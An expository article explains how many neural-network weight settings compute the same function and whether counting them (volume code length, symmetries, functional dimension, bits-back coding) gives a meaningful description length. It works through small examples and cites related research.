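# Counting equivalent weight settings as a measure of a neural network's description length

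## Weight settings, functions and code lengths

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Once every weight has a value, the network gives a definite output for each input, so it computes a function. Training is a search for weights whose function fits some data. Although the search is over weights, the function alone determines the network's output for inputs not in the data.

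Very different weight settings can give exactly the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. If someone picks the weights at random, functions with many settings come up more often than functions with few. Information theory converts any probability into a length in bits, so the settings behind a function yield a number that looks like a description length for it. Researchers disagree about whether it is one in any useful sense. The disagreement matters because many explanations of why trained networks predict well on new data appeal to short descriptions or simplicity.

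### From weights to functions

The *parameter-function map* takes a setting of all a network's weights to the function the network then computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) use the name in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*. They compare functions by outputs alone, so two networks that reach the same outputs through different internal steps count as one function. Which settings count as the same function also depends on the inputs used for the comparison. One of their test networks takes seven yes-or-no inputs, which have 128 possible combinations, so a function there is a list of 128 answers. For a larger network they compare outputs on a sample of 1,000 images, and two settings that agree on all 1,000 count as the same function even if they differ on some other image.

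The *fibre* of a function is the set of all weight settings that compute it. Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, write it as π⁻¹(f), where π is the parameter-function map and f is the function. *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (2025) connects fibres to identifiability, the problem of recovering a model's weights from the function they define. If a fibre contains more than one setting, the function alone is not enough to tell which one produced it. *Degeneracy* is the general term for many weight settings computing the same, or nearly the same, function. Its sources include symmetries of the architecture and hidden units that don't affect the output.

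To compare the sizes of fibres, we measure them with a *prior*, the probability distribution from which one imagines drawing the weights before training. It could be a uniform distribution over a box or a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution around zero, for instance. The probability of a function is the share of the prior that falls on its fibre. For a small network, one can estimate this probability by drawing weights many times and counting how often each function turns up. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this with up to ten billion draws. In their review of this work in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) note that these probabilities can differ between functions by orders of magnitude. The prior is used here only to measure fibres, so a function can have a high probability under it whether or not training ever finds that function.

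### From probabilities to bits

A code assigns each item in a list a string of binary digits, called its codeword. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) uses only prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. A receiver can then tell where each codeword ends without needing separators. For three items, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code, but 0, 10 and 01 do not, because 01 begins with 0.

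A prefix code can have only a limited number of short codewords. Of all infinite strings of 0s and 1s, half begin with 0 and a quarter begin with 10. In general, a fraction 2^(−L) of the strings begin with any given codeword of L digits. No string can begin with two different codewords of a prefix code, so the fractions for all its codewords add up to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality. Conversely, for any list of whole-number lengths whose fractions add up to at most 1, there is a prefix code with those lengths.

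Probabilities satisfy the same limit, since they add up to 1. We can therefore assign an item of probability p a fraction p of the strings by giving it a codeword of −log₂ p binary digits. That is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and about ten bits for one in a thousand. Usually −log₂ p is not a whole number, and rounding it up adds less than one bit. Grünwald drops the rounding because in this field only the lengths matter and nobody sends the actual strings.

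Sender and receiver have to agree on the code before they know which item will come up. Anyone can invent a code afterwards that gives that item the codeword 1, but such a code compresses nothing. With a code agreed in advance, the chance of shortening a random sequence of coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. One can use a code with lengths −log₂ p without believing that items arrive with probability p, but if they do, no other code is shorter on average.

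The minimum description length principle connects probabilities with code lengths by treating learning as compression. Its oldest form uses a *two-part code*. The sender describes a model and then uses it to describe the data, and the best model gives the shortest total description. Grünwald illustrates this with points scattered around a curve. A high-degree polynomial passes through every point, so the second part is short, but its list of coefficients is long. A straight line has a short description but leaves large errors to encode. A polynomial of intermediate degree usually gives the shortest total.

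For neural networks, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, build a two-part code from three ingredients: a countable set of hypotheses (weight settings at some finite precision), a map from hypotheses to functions, and a prior α over the hypotheses. Alice and Bob both hold the inputs X, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels Y. If she picks the weight setting h, her message has length

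−log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y | X, h).

The second term is a classifier's ordinary training loss, summed over the data and expressed in bits. The first term is the *weight code length*, the number of bits needed to write down one particular weight vector in the agreed code. This term is troublesome because, as Grünwald points out, any hypothesis can have a very long description under one code and quite a short one under another, so the procedure risks becoming arbitrary without some principle for choosing the code.

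### Nine settings and three functions

The two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x shows what changes when Alice describes a function instead of a weight setting. The weights a and b are drawn independently from −1, 0 and 1 with equal chances, which gives nine settings, each with probability 1/9. The product a·b is always −1, 0 or 1, so the network can compute only three functions.

| Function | Settings (a, b) that compute it | Share of the prior | Volume code length | Saving on 3.17 bits |
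|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0), (−1, 0) | 5/9 | 0.85 bits | 2.32 bits |
| x | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | 2/9 | 2.17 bits | 1 bit |
| −x | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | 2/9 | 2.17 bits | 1 bit |

Alice needs log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits to send Bob the setting (−1, −1), because it is one of nine equally probable settings. Bob then knows that the function is x. He also knows that both weights are negative rather than positive, which has no effect on any output. If Alice sends only the function, she needs −log₂(2/9) = 2.17 bits. This is the *volume code length*, the negative base-2 logarithm of the function's share of the prior. It is one bit shorter because she doesn't specify which of the two equivalent settings she has. For the zero function, which has five equivalent settings, the message is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits shorter.

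In general, if n out of N equally probable settings compute a function, the volume code length is log₂ N − log₂ n, which is the code length of one setting minus the logarithm of the number of equivalent settings. If the labels follow the function −x exactly, every setting in its fibre predicts them equally well. The second part of the message is then the same whichever setting Alice picks, so the difference between 3.17 and 2.17 bits comes entirely from the first part.

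Real codewords come close to these ideal lengths. If the zero function has the codeword 0, and x and −x have the codewords 10 and 11, the average length for a function drawn at random from the prior is 13/9, or 1.444 bits, against an ideal average of 1.436. Specifying the weights takes at least 3.17 bits on average. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a general version of this comparison for the part of a network that turns inputs into internal representations. The ideal average length for the function is at most the ideal average length for the weights, which is at most the average length under any prefix code for the weights.

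A different prior changes the figures. If each weight is 0 with probability 1/2, and 1 or −1 with probability 1/4 each, the zero function has probability 3/4 and a volume code length of 0.42 bits, while x and −x each have probability 1/8 and a volume code length of 3 bits. Individual settings now differ in code length, with 2 bits for (0, 0) and 4 bits for (1, 1), so one has to add up their probabilities instead of counting them. The saving on the zero function, measured against its cheapest setting, falls to 1.58 bits, although the fibre still has five members.

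### Equal, nearly equal and nearby

Requiring functions to be exactly equal causes trouble in real networks, whose weights vary almost continuously. Let a and b in the same network be any real numbers, a case that Portilheiro and colleagues work through using the letters u and v. Every pair with a·b = 1/2 now gives the function x/2, so doubling a and halving b leaves the function unchanged. These pairs form the function's fibre, a curve with two branches running off to infinity. Because a curve has no area, its probability under a uniform or Gaussian prior is zero, and the code length, minus the logarithm of that probability, is infinite. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, observes more generally that when a network's weights are real-valued, an exact description of where a function lies in weight space can take infinitely many bits.

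The remedy is a *tolerance*, a limit on how far two networks' outputs may differ while counting as the same function. The *volume* of a function is the share of the prior that falls on settings that compute it within the tolerance. Suppose a and b are uniform between −1 and 1, inputs lie in the same range, and outputs may differ by at most 0.01. The settings that compute x/2 within this tolerance form two thin strips with 0.69% of the prior, so its volume code length is 7.2 bits. The zero function has 5.6% of the prior and a code length of 4.2 bits. Both code lengths would grow at a tighter tolerance.

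The prior must also have a finite total. If it were spread evenly over the whole plane, the strips would have infinite area and no function would have a share. A bounded box or a Gaussian prior avoids this. Portilheiro and colleagues use a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which amounts to a Gaussian prior. Infinite volumes also occur in practice. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) trained a small network on images of handwritten digits in which several pixels were never used. The weights attached to those pixels could take any value without changing the network's outputs on those images.

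Authors set the tolerance in different ways. Bushnaq requires the log-probabilities that two networks give to a label to differ by no more than ε on every possible input. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, limit the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It equals the average number of extra bits per item that a sender needs when using a code built for the wrong distribution. Scherlis and Belrose average the KL divergence over a set of inputs, and contrast this with a looser test that requires only low loss on labelled data. Under the looser test, two networks that both fit the data well can count as equivalent even where their predictions differ. Pakman and colleagues use "volume" differently, applying it to the weights that fit the training data perfectly, and ask how many of those also do well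 on new data.

A volume can cover the whole fibre or only the surroundings of one weight vector. In the example with x/2, one strip has both weights positive and the other has both negative, and every path between them leaves the tolerance. By symmetry, each strip holds half the volume. A search that starts from one weight vector and explores only the points connected to it will therefore find at most one strip, giving a code length of at least 8.2 bits instead of the 7.2 bits for the whole fibre. The part of the volume that lies in one connected neighbourhood of a particular weight vector is its *local volume*. Scherlis and Belrose define the neighbourhood more narrowly, as the points reachable from that vector in a straight line without exceeding the tolerance, which excludes much of a curved strip. Since a local volume is never larger than the whole, a code length computed from it is an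 upper limit on the volume code length.

For networks of practical size, these shares are tiny. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random draw has a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in the neighbourhood of Pythia 31M, a small language model. That corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits.

### One question and three answers

Which of these lengths, if any, is the description length of the function that a trained network computes?

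One measure of description length is the volume code length used by Urdshals and colleagues, which gives a hypothesis a shorter description the more of a given architecture's weight space it fills.

For Shaw and colleagues, the weight code length of a single well-chosen vector is enough, because they ask only that at least one setting computing a function have a code about as short as the shortest program for that function. The length of that program is the function's Kolmogorov complexity.

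On the remaining view, neither length measures how simple a function is. One possible reason is that every description length depends on an encoding that someone chose, as *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues. Another is that simplicity belongs to the function's behaviour and not to its weights, which is the starting point of *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

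## How many weight settings compute the same function

A function's volume code length depends on the prior probability of its fibre. Some settings in a fibre come from symmetries that apply to every function the network can compute, and these shorten all the code lengths by about the same amount. Other settings exist only because a particular function leaves part of the network unused, so a function that uses less of the network can have a much shorter code length.

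A network with one hidden layer is enough to show most of this. It computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_hσ(w_h·x + b_h) + c.

Each of the first h terms is a *hidden unit*. The unit multiplies the inputs x by its incoming weights w, adds a bias b, and applies a fixed activation function σ. It then multiplies the result by its outgoing weights a to get its contribution to the outputs. Common choices of σ are tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise.

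The numbers below are for a 784–512–10 network, which has 784 inputs, 512 hidden units and 10 outputs. This is a typical size for classifying 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each hidden unit has 784 incoming weights, one bias and 10 outgoing weights, or 795 numbers. With the 10 output biases, the network has 407,050 weights, counting biases as weights. Writing down one setting at 8 bits per weight takes 3,256,400 bits.

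### Permutations, sign flips and rescaling

Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function a network computes, because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino, 2024) represents this with a matrix that reorders the rows of incoming weights, while its transpose reorders the columns of outgoing weights to match. If all h hidden units differ, reordering them gives h! equivalent settings, including the original.

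For 512 units, log₂(512!) is about 3,875 bits, or 0.12% of the 3,256,400 bits. Alice, the sender from the previous section, can save those 3,875 bits by agreeing with Bob to always send the units in order of their biases and using a code with no codewords for any other order.

Tanh networks have a further symmetry because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves its contribution unchanged. Each unit's signs can be reversed independently, which multiplies the number of equivalent settings by 2^h and adds another 512 bits.

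ReLU units have no sign symmetry, but ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z) for any positive k. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by k and dividing its outgoing weights by k therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Since k can be any positive number, the equivalent settings form a continuous curve that extends to infinity, like the pairs with a·b = 1/2 in the earlier example. As in that example, volumes are infinite unless the prior has a finite total.

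A finite prior cuts the curves off, and it cuts some shorter than others. Suppose a ReLU unit has one incoming weight and one outgoing weight, both uniform between 0 and 1, and no bias. If their product is 1/2, the incoming weight can vary only by a factor of 2 before one of the weights leaves the range. If the product is 1/100, it can vary by a factor of 100. The probability density of a product s is −ln s, so at a tight tolerance the smaller slope has 6.6 times the volume, a difference of 2.7 bits. Rescaling thus gives some advantage to functions with small slopes. (It also changes the local volume around a weight vector, which complicates the measurements discussed later.)

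*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these symmetries and traces many of them to one rule. If transforming the input of an activation function has the same effect as transforming its output, the weights before the function can apply the transformation and the weights after it can undo it. Other parts of a network, such as the softmax function, have their own symmetries. Softmax converts a classifier's ten output scores into probabilities, and adding the same number to all ten scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the 784–512–10 network, we can therefore add the same 512 numbers to the weights leading into each output, and one more number to every output bias. If we compare functions by their probabilities, this gives 513 *flat directions* in weight space, along which the weights can move without changing the function.

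The symmetries are larger in transformers, the architecture behind language models. A transformer's attention heads compare pieces of the input using the product of a query matrix and a key matrix. Multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix and the other by the corresponding inverse leaves the product unchanged. A head with 64 dimensions that reads 512-dimensional inputs therefore has 64² = 4,096 flat directions among its 65,536 query and key weights, or about 6%. Rescaling in the image classifier gives only 512 flat directions among 407,050 parameters, or about 0.1%. But the head's share is still the same for every function.

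### Dead and duplicate units

A *dead unit* has no effect on the output. The simplest way to get one is to set its outgoing weights to zero. Its 784 incoming weights and its bias can then take any values. With 8-bit weights, this gives 256^785 equivalent settings, or 6,280 bits. A single dead unit therefore adds more to the logarithm of the count than the 512! possible orderings of the hidden units.

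A ReLU unit can also be dead because its input is never positive. Pixel values are never negative, so a unit with negative incoming weights and a negative bias gives 0 on every image. Its outgoing weights can take any value, and its incoming weights and bias can take any negative value, without changing the function. If each of these 785 incoming weights and bias is equally likely to be positive or negative, a random unit has all of them negative with probability 2^(−785).

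The same thing happens in deeper layers, because the inputs they receive from the previous ReLU layer are never negative. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) shows that a unit with n such inputs has a probability of at least 1/2^(n+1) of being dead in this way. The bound is weak unless the network is narrow or very deep. It guarantees about a 5% chance of at least one such unit in a network with ten layers of ten units, and less than 0.02% with twenty layers of twenty.

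*Duplicate units* have the same incoming weights and bias. Two of them contribute

a₁σ(w·x + b) + a₂σ(w·x + b) = (a₁ + a₂)σ(w·x + b),

so only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, and they can share it in any proportion. In the 784–512–10 network, this frees ten weights, one for each output. The 785 incoming numbers still have to match, apart from a possible rescaling. Duplicate pairs therefore take up far less of weight space than dead units, which free 785 weights and constrain only ten.

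*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues these possibilities for networks with one hidden layer. They include "zero groups", whose units cancel each other out. For example, two duplicate units with opposite outgoing weights cancel whatever their shared incoming weights are. ReLU networks have additional groups because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Two units whose incoming weights point in opposite directions can therefore combine into a linear function, and several such functions can replace or cancel one another.

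Theiss and colleagues call a setting *irreducible* if none of their symmetries leads to an equivalent setting with fewer hidden units. Any other setting is overparameterized. Dead units, duplicates and zero groups require spare units, so they appear only in overparameterized settings. The more spare units a network has, the more ways there are to set their weights without changing the function.

### When the simple symmetries are the only ones

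Sussmann proved in 1992 that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function have the same weights up to permutations and sign flips, so a fibre contains no other weight settings. The main condition is that the networks are minimal, meaning that no smaller network computes the function. Zhao and colleagues list similar results for several other kinds of network, including recurrent tanh networks and networks of Gaussian bumps.

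If a function needs all 512 units of a tanh network, 2^512 × 512! weight settings compute it. The base-2 logarithm of that count is about 4,387 bits. If 511 units are enough, the count is infinite for real-valued weights, because the spare unit's outgoing weights can be set to zero and its incoming weights can then take any value.

ReLU networks with one hidden layer are similar, but have rescaling in place of sign flips. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) cites earlier work by Petzka and colleagues showing that almost every setting of such a network has only the permutation and rescaling symmetries. The exceptions include settings where two units switch on and off along the same boundary. With more hidden layers, the settings with extra redundancy no longer form a negligible set.

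### Flat directions that exist only at some settings

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, use the term "hidden symmetries" for redundancy in ReLU networks beyond permutation and rescaling. They describe four ways it can arise:

- A unit may be inactive on every input and remain so when its weights change slightly.
- Two units in consecutive layers may never be active at the same time. The weight between them then has no effect, because either the first unit sends 0 or the second one outputs 0 anyway.
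- A later layer may output 0 over a whole range of inputs, which erases whatever the earlier layers computed there.
- The outputs of a layer may all lie in a flat subspace. A unit in the next layer can then change its weights in ways that make no difference on that subspace.

The redundancy at a given weight setting can be calculated from its *functional dimension*, roughly the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the function. One way to compute the functional dimension is to take the derivatives of the outputs on many inputs with respect to each weight, arrange them in a matrix, and find the matrix's rank. Subtracting the functional dimension from the number of weights gives the number of flat directions.

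Grigsby and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, give an example with seven weights. The network has one input, two hidden ReLU units and an output that also passes through a ReLU:

f(x) = ReLU(e·ReLU(ax + b) + g·ReLU(cx + d) + k).

If d is negative and the other weights are positive, the graph of f is level, then rises, then changes slope. Five numbers describe it: the positions of the two bends, the two slopes and the starting height. The functional dimension is therefore 5, and the two remaining directions in weight space rescale the two hidden units.

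Now let c and g be positive and the other five weights negative. The first hidden unit is active on some inputs, but there it only makes the sum more negative, so the final ReLU still returns 0. The graph of f is 0 up to a single bend and then rises in a straight line. The position of the bend and the slope of the line determine f, so the functional dimension is 2 and there are five flat directions. The architecture is the same in both cases, but the simpler graph has more flat directions.

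Two weight settings that compute the same function can have different functional dimensions. In this network, one setting for ReLU(x + 1) has two active units that each produce part of the slope, and its functional dimension is at least 4. At another setting, a single unit produces the whole slope while the final ReLU erases the other unit's contribution, and the functional dimension is 2. A fibre may therefore have parts with different numbers of flat directions, so inspecting one weight vector is not enough to determine how degenerate the function is as a whole.

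Rescaling alone limits the functional dimension to at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, which is 406,538 for the 784–512–10 network. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every fully connected ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers are all at least two units wide reaches this limit at some settings. In each of these architectures, the settings that have only the simple symmetries occupy a positive volume.

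The size of that region depends on the network's shape. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick estimated the functional dimension of 5,000 randomly initialized settings for each of several architectures with as many inputs as units in each hidden layer. The table gives the share of settings that reached the upper limit.

| Width | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

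These estimates of dimension can be too low but not too high, since a finite sample of inputs may miss a region where some weight matters. Extra flat directions were common, especially in the deeper networks. When the researchers kept the number of inputs at five and widened only the hidden layers, the share of networks with full dimension fell slightly instead of rising.

Dead units do not seem to explain all of this. In some architectures the estimated dimensions clustered at values one layer-width apart, but a dead unit should lower the dimension by about twice the width, and a pair of units that are never active together should lower it by one. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick suspect the cause is erasure by later layers or outputs confined to a subspace, but they leave the question open.

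Examining a network layer by layer can also miss some of its redundancy. Gegenfurtner and colleagues built networks in which each pair of consecutive layers, taken alone, has only the simple symmetries, but the whole network has additional ones.

### Even and uneven redundancy

When comparing functions, how evenly a redundancy is spread across them matters much more than how large it is. Almost every weight setting has 512! reordered copies, whichever function it computes. If we keep only one copy of each, every function's count and the total fall by the same factor, so each function's share of the prior is unchanged. Permutations shorten every function's code by the same 3,875 bits relative to writing out a full weight vector, so the differences in length between functions don't change. The same is true of sign flips and, apart from the preference for small slopes, roughly true of rescaling.

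A theorem about ReLU networks comes close to drawing this line. In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) consider rules that take every weight setting to one that computes the same function. They require each rule to be smooth enough that its behaviour near one point determines it everywhere, which excludes rules that rearrange the weights in one region and do nothing elsewhere. For fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, the only rules left are permutations combined with positive rescalings. The freedom that comes from a dead unit therefore does not extend to a symmetry of the whole weight space.

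Deng and colleagues then work out how much these two symmetries reduce the number of different functions a network can compute. They measure this with the *covering number*, the size of the smallest list of functions that has an entry within ε of every function the network can compute. If Alice and Bob share this list, she can describe any of the network's functions to within ε with a codeword whose length in bits is log₂ of the covering number, rounded up.

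Let S be the number of weights, all confined to a fixed range. Placing a fine grid over the S-dimensional weight space gives a covering number of order ε^(−S). Deng and colleagues improve on this in two steps. They first rescale each unit until one of its weights reaches the edge of the allowed range, which removes one dimension per unit. They then keep only one of each set of grid points that differ by a permutation. With H hidden units that can be rescaled and G possible permutations, the covering number is at most

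(C/G) · ε^(−(S − H)),

where C depends on the architecture but not on ε. They also prove that the exponent S − H cannot be any smaller. The division by G is also unavoidable in the limit of small ε for networks with one hidden layer, and for deeper ones if almost all their settings have only the simple symmetries.

Accounting for permutations and rescaling divides the bound by a huge factor but saves relatively few bits. For a network with 128 hidden units in one layer, permutations divide the bound by 128!, or about 3.9 × 10^215, and at ε = 0.01 rescaling divides it by another 10^256. Together these save fewer than 1,600 bits. In the 784–512–10 network, rescaling lowers the exponent from 407,050 to 406,538, or by 0.13%. The relative saving is largest in narrow networks with few inputs, where it can approach a third. Deng and colleagues describe both reductions as lower-order corrections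 in wide, deep networks. Even with these reductions, the code gives every function on the list a codeword of the same length, so codeword length does not distinguish simple functions from complex ones.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that networks can do without the even symmetries. In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) built networks whose hidden units are not interchangeable. In one design, they froze some of each unit's weights at random values, using a different pattern for each unit. In Bayesian learning, which averages predictions over many plausible weight settings, their networks trained faster and performed better than standard ones. This suggests that the h! copies don't explain why networks predict well. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing the symmetries, though, because freezing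 weights also changes which functions a network can compute and how probable each one is.

Suppose the 784–512–10 network has tanh units and a uniform prior over 8-bit weights, and we compare two functions it can compute. The first needs all 512 hidden units, while a network with 256 can compute the second. For the second function, we count only the settings in which the 256 spare units are dead, meaning that their outgoing weights are zero, so the right-hand column understates how many settings compute it. The spare units' other weights are free, so counting all their possible values already includes reorderings of those units.

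| | Needs 512 units | Needs 256 units |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangements of the units in use | 512!, or 3,875 bits | 512!/256!, or 2,191 bits |
| Sign flips of the units in use | 2^512, or 512 bits | 2^256, or 256 bits |
| Free incoming weights of spare units | none | 200,960 weights, or 1,607,680 bits |
| Total saving | 4,387 bits | at least 1,610,127 bits |
| Volume code length | about 3,252,000 bits | at most about 1,646,000 bits |

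The smaller function's code is about half as long, and nearly all of the difference comes from the free weights. Each additional unit that a function doesn't need shortens its code by roughly 6,280 bits, because specifying all 795 weights of a unit in use takes 6,360 bits, while making the unit dead takes at most 80, enough to set its ten outgoing weights to zero. A random draw of the weights is therefore far more likely to produce any particular function that needs few units than any particular function that needs many. A theorem in the next section, about learning from data that a narrow network generated, uses the same counting.

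In this sense, volume can favour simple functions, provided that "simple" means needing few units of the given network. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick conjecture more broadly that settings with low functional dimension compute less complex functions that tend to predict well on new data. They leave this question to future work, and their experiments cover only untrained networks.

In deep ReLU networks, redundancy can also be uneven because a function can gain volume even though it uses every unit. Grillo and Montúfar found a region of weight space, again with positive volume, where the settings have flat directions beyond rescaling, even though no network with fewer units in one layer and no more in the others computes the same function.

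## Why volume can serve as a code length

To send a function directly in its volume code length, Alice and Bob would need a list of every function the network can compute, with each function's share of the prior. Nobody can draw up such a list for a network of practical size. Alice and Bob can agree on a code for weight vectors instead, but then Alice uses extra bits to specify which of several equivalent settings she has.

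Bits-back coding lets Alice use her choice among equivalent weight settings to carry part of another message, so the function adds only its volume code length to the total. This length also matters for learning, because a theorem uses it to give an upper bound on the number of training examples needed to learn the function.

### Getting the bits back

*Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) credits the method first to Wallace in 1990. Hinton and van Camp developed it for neural networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). The method is easiest to follow in the small network f(x) = a·b·x, with its nine equally probable weight settings. Alice wants to send Bob the function f(x) = x, and she also has a compressed file that she would have to send him anyway.

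1. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both compute x. Alice looks at the next bit of the file and picks (1, 1) if it is 0 and (−1, −1) if it is 1. Suppose it is 1.
2. She sends (−1, −1), which takes 3.17 bits.
3. Bob multiplies the two weights and finds that the function is x. He can work out that (1, 1) would have done just as well.
4. Since Alice picked (−1, −1), the next bit of the file must be 1. Bob writes it down, and Alice doesn't have to send it.

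The message took 3.17 bits and delivered one bit of the file, so the function cost 2.17 bits. This is its volume code length.

The zero function has five settings, and five options don't correspond to a whole number of bits. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) explains the standard solution. A good compressor turns its input into bits that look random, so running the decompressor on random bits produces items with the probabilities the code assumes. Alice can "decompress" the start of her file into one of the five settings, and Bob can compress that setting to get the start of the file back. On average, the choice carries log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.

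*Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (Flamich, 2025) gives the general procedure. The net code length is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole class of equivalent settings. Alice and Bob need a code for individual settings, a way to pick a random member of the class, and a way for Bob to tell which class that member belongs to. They don't need a model of the class's probability.

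If the prior is not uniform, Alice minimizes the average net length by picking each setting in proportion to its prior probability. Under the earlier prior that makes each weight 0 half the time, the setting (0, 0) takes 2 bits to encode, and the other four settings for the zero function take 3 bits each. Alice therefore picks (0, 0) with probability 1/3, which returns 1.58 bits, and each of the others with probability 1/6, which returns 2.58 bits. The net length is 0.42 bits for every setting, the same as the function's volume code length. If Alice picked all five with equal probability, the average net length would be 0.48 bits.

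### Weights without exact values

Hinton and van Camp applied the idea to weights that have no single correct value. In their method, training gives each weight a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and spread. A wide spread means the weight's exact value hardly matters. Let Q be this distribution and P the prior that Alice and Bob have agreed on.

Alice uses random bits to pick a precise value w from Q, rounded to a very fine step t. Sending w in a code based on P takes −log₂ t − log₂ P(w) bits, which is a lot because t is small. She then sends the network's errors on the training examples, and Bob uses them to correct the outputs. Since he now has all the training data, he can run the same learning algorithm as Alice and arrive at the same Q. From Q and w he recovers the −log₂ t − log₂ Q(w) bits that she used to pick w. The step t cancels, leaving a net cost of

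log₂ Q(w) − log₂ P(w).

Averaged over the values Alice might pick, this is the KL divergence of Q from the prior.

Finer rounding therefore doesn't increase the net code length. Suppose a weight has a uniform prior between −1 and 1, and any value in an interval of width 1/8 will do. With steps of 2^(−10), there are 2,048 possible values, of which 128 lie in the interval. Alice sends 11 bits and gets 7 back. With steps of 2^(−20), she sends 21 bits and gets 17 back. The net length is 4 bits in both cases because the interval contains 1/16 of the prior. An exact real number would take infinitely many bits to write down, but Alice would get all but 4 of them back.

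The same calculation works for a region of any shape in weight space. If Alice picks a point in the region with probability proportional to the prior, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the region's share of the prior. With a uniform prior, she picks uniformly within the region. Scherlis and Belrose use this argument to interpret the local volume around a trained network as a description length. All the networks in the neighbourhood make similar predictions, so Alice can send any of them. They assume a uniform choice even when the prior is Gaussian, and the description length then also depends on the region's average squared distance from the origin.

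Hinton and van Camp tested their method on a small problem, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements. They had 105 training cases for a network with 521 weights. Noisier weights take fewer bits to send but make the errors larger, so training had to balance the two. The resulting network's squared error on new molecules was 0.286 times that of always guessing the average. This ratio was 0.967 for a network trained without noise or any penalty on the weights, and 0.317 for one trained with an ordinary penalty on squared weights.

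However, a different solution had the shortest total description. All its weights except the output bias were equal and negative, and it predicted no better than the average. Hinton and van Camp called this "a serious embarrassment" for either the minimum description length principle or their way of describing the weights. Their method treats the weights as independent, which could matter here because it overstates the information in weights that vary together.

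Bits-back coding also requires the sender to have enough other data to send, as *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) points out. If Alice has none, she can make her choice with random digits, but Bob gains nothing by recovering them. The volume code length is thus the number of bits that a function adds to a longer message. A file that contained only the function would need more bits than this.

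When there are many items to send, each can carry part of the one before. Townsend, Bird and Barber (2019), in *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding*, brought bits-back coding into practical data compression with machine learning. It is also the basis of shuffle coding, which *Singular Relative Entropy Coding with Bits-Back Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes as state of the art for unordered data. Shuffle coding recovers the bits used to specify an arbitrary order for unordered items, and interchangeable hidden units have the same kind of redundancy.

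### Collecting bits from language models

He and colleagues used bits-back coding to shrink the files of real language models, starting from models that the pruning method SliceGPT had already made smaller. SliceGPT rotates a transformer's internal representations to line up with their most important directions, then cuts off the least important ones. It also adds matrices to connections that normally pass information along unchanged. These matrices make it possible to rotate the output of one part of the model by any amount and undo the rotation in the parts that receive it, a symmetry that ordinary transformers lack. Each transformer block allows two such rotations.

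The "other message" is the model itself. The encoder writes the model's first layer to the file. For each later weight matrix, it removes some bits from the file, turns them into a random rotation, applies that rotation to the matrix, and writes the result. The decoder works backwards from the end of the file. Every matrix had a standard orientation before the encoder rotated it, so the decoder can work out the rotation, turn it back into bits and return them to the file. Each direction could still point either way, so the encoder adds one bit per direction to settle which.

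A rotation in D dimensions has D(D − 1)/2 free numbers, and each one saves 16 bits at the precision He and colleagues used. They calculated that this should make the transformer blocks about 10% smaller. The measured saving was 3–5% for models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights. They attribute the gap mainly to the large input and output layers, which the calculation leaves out.

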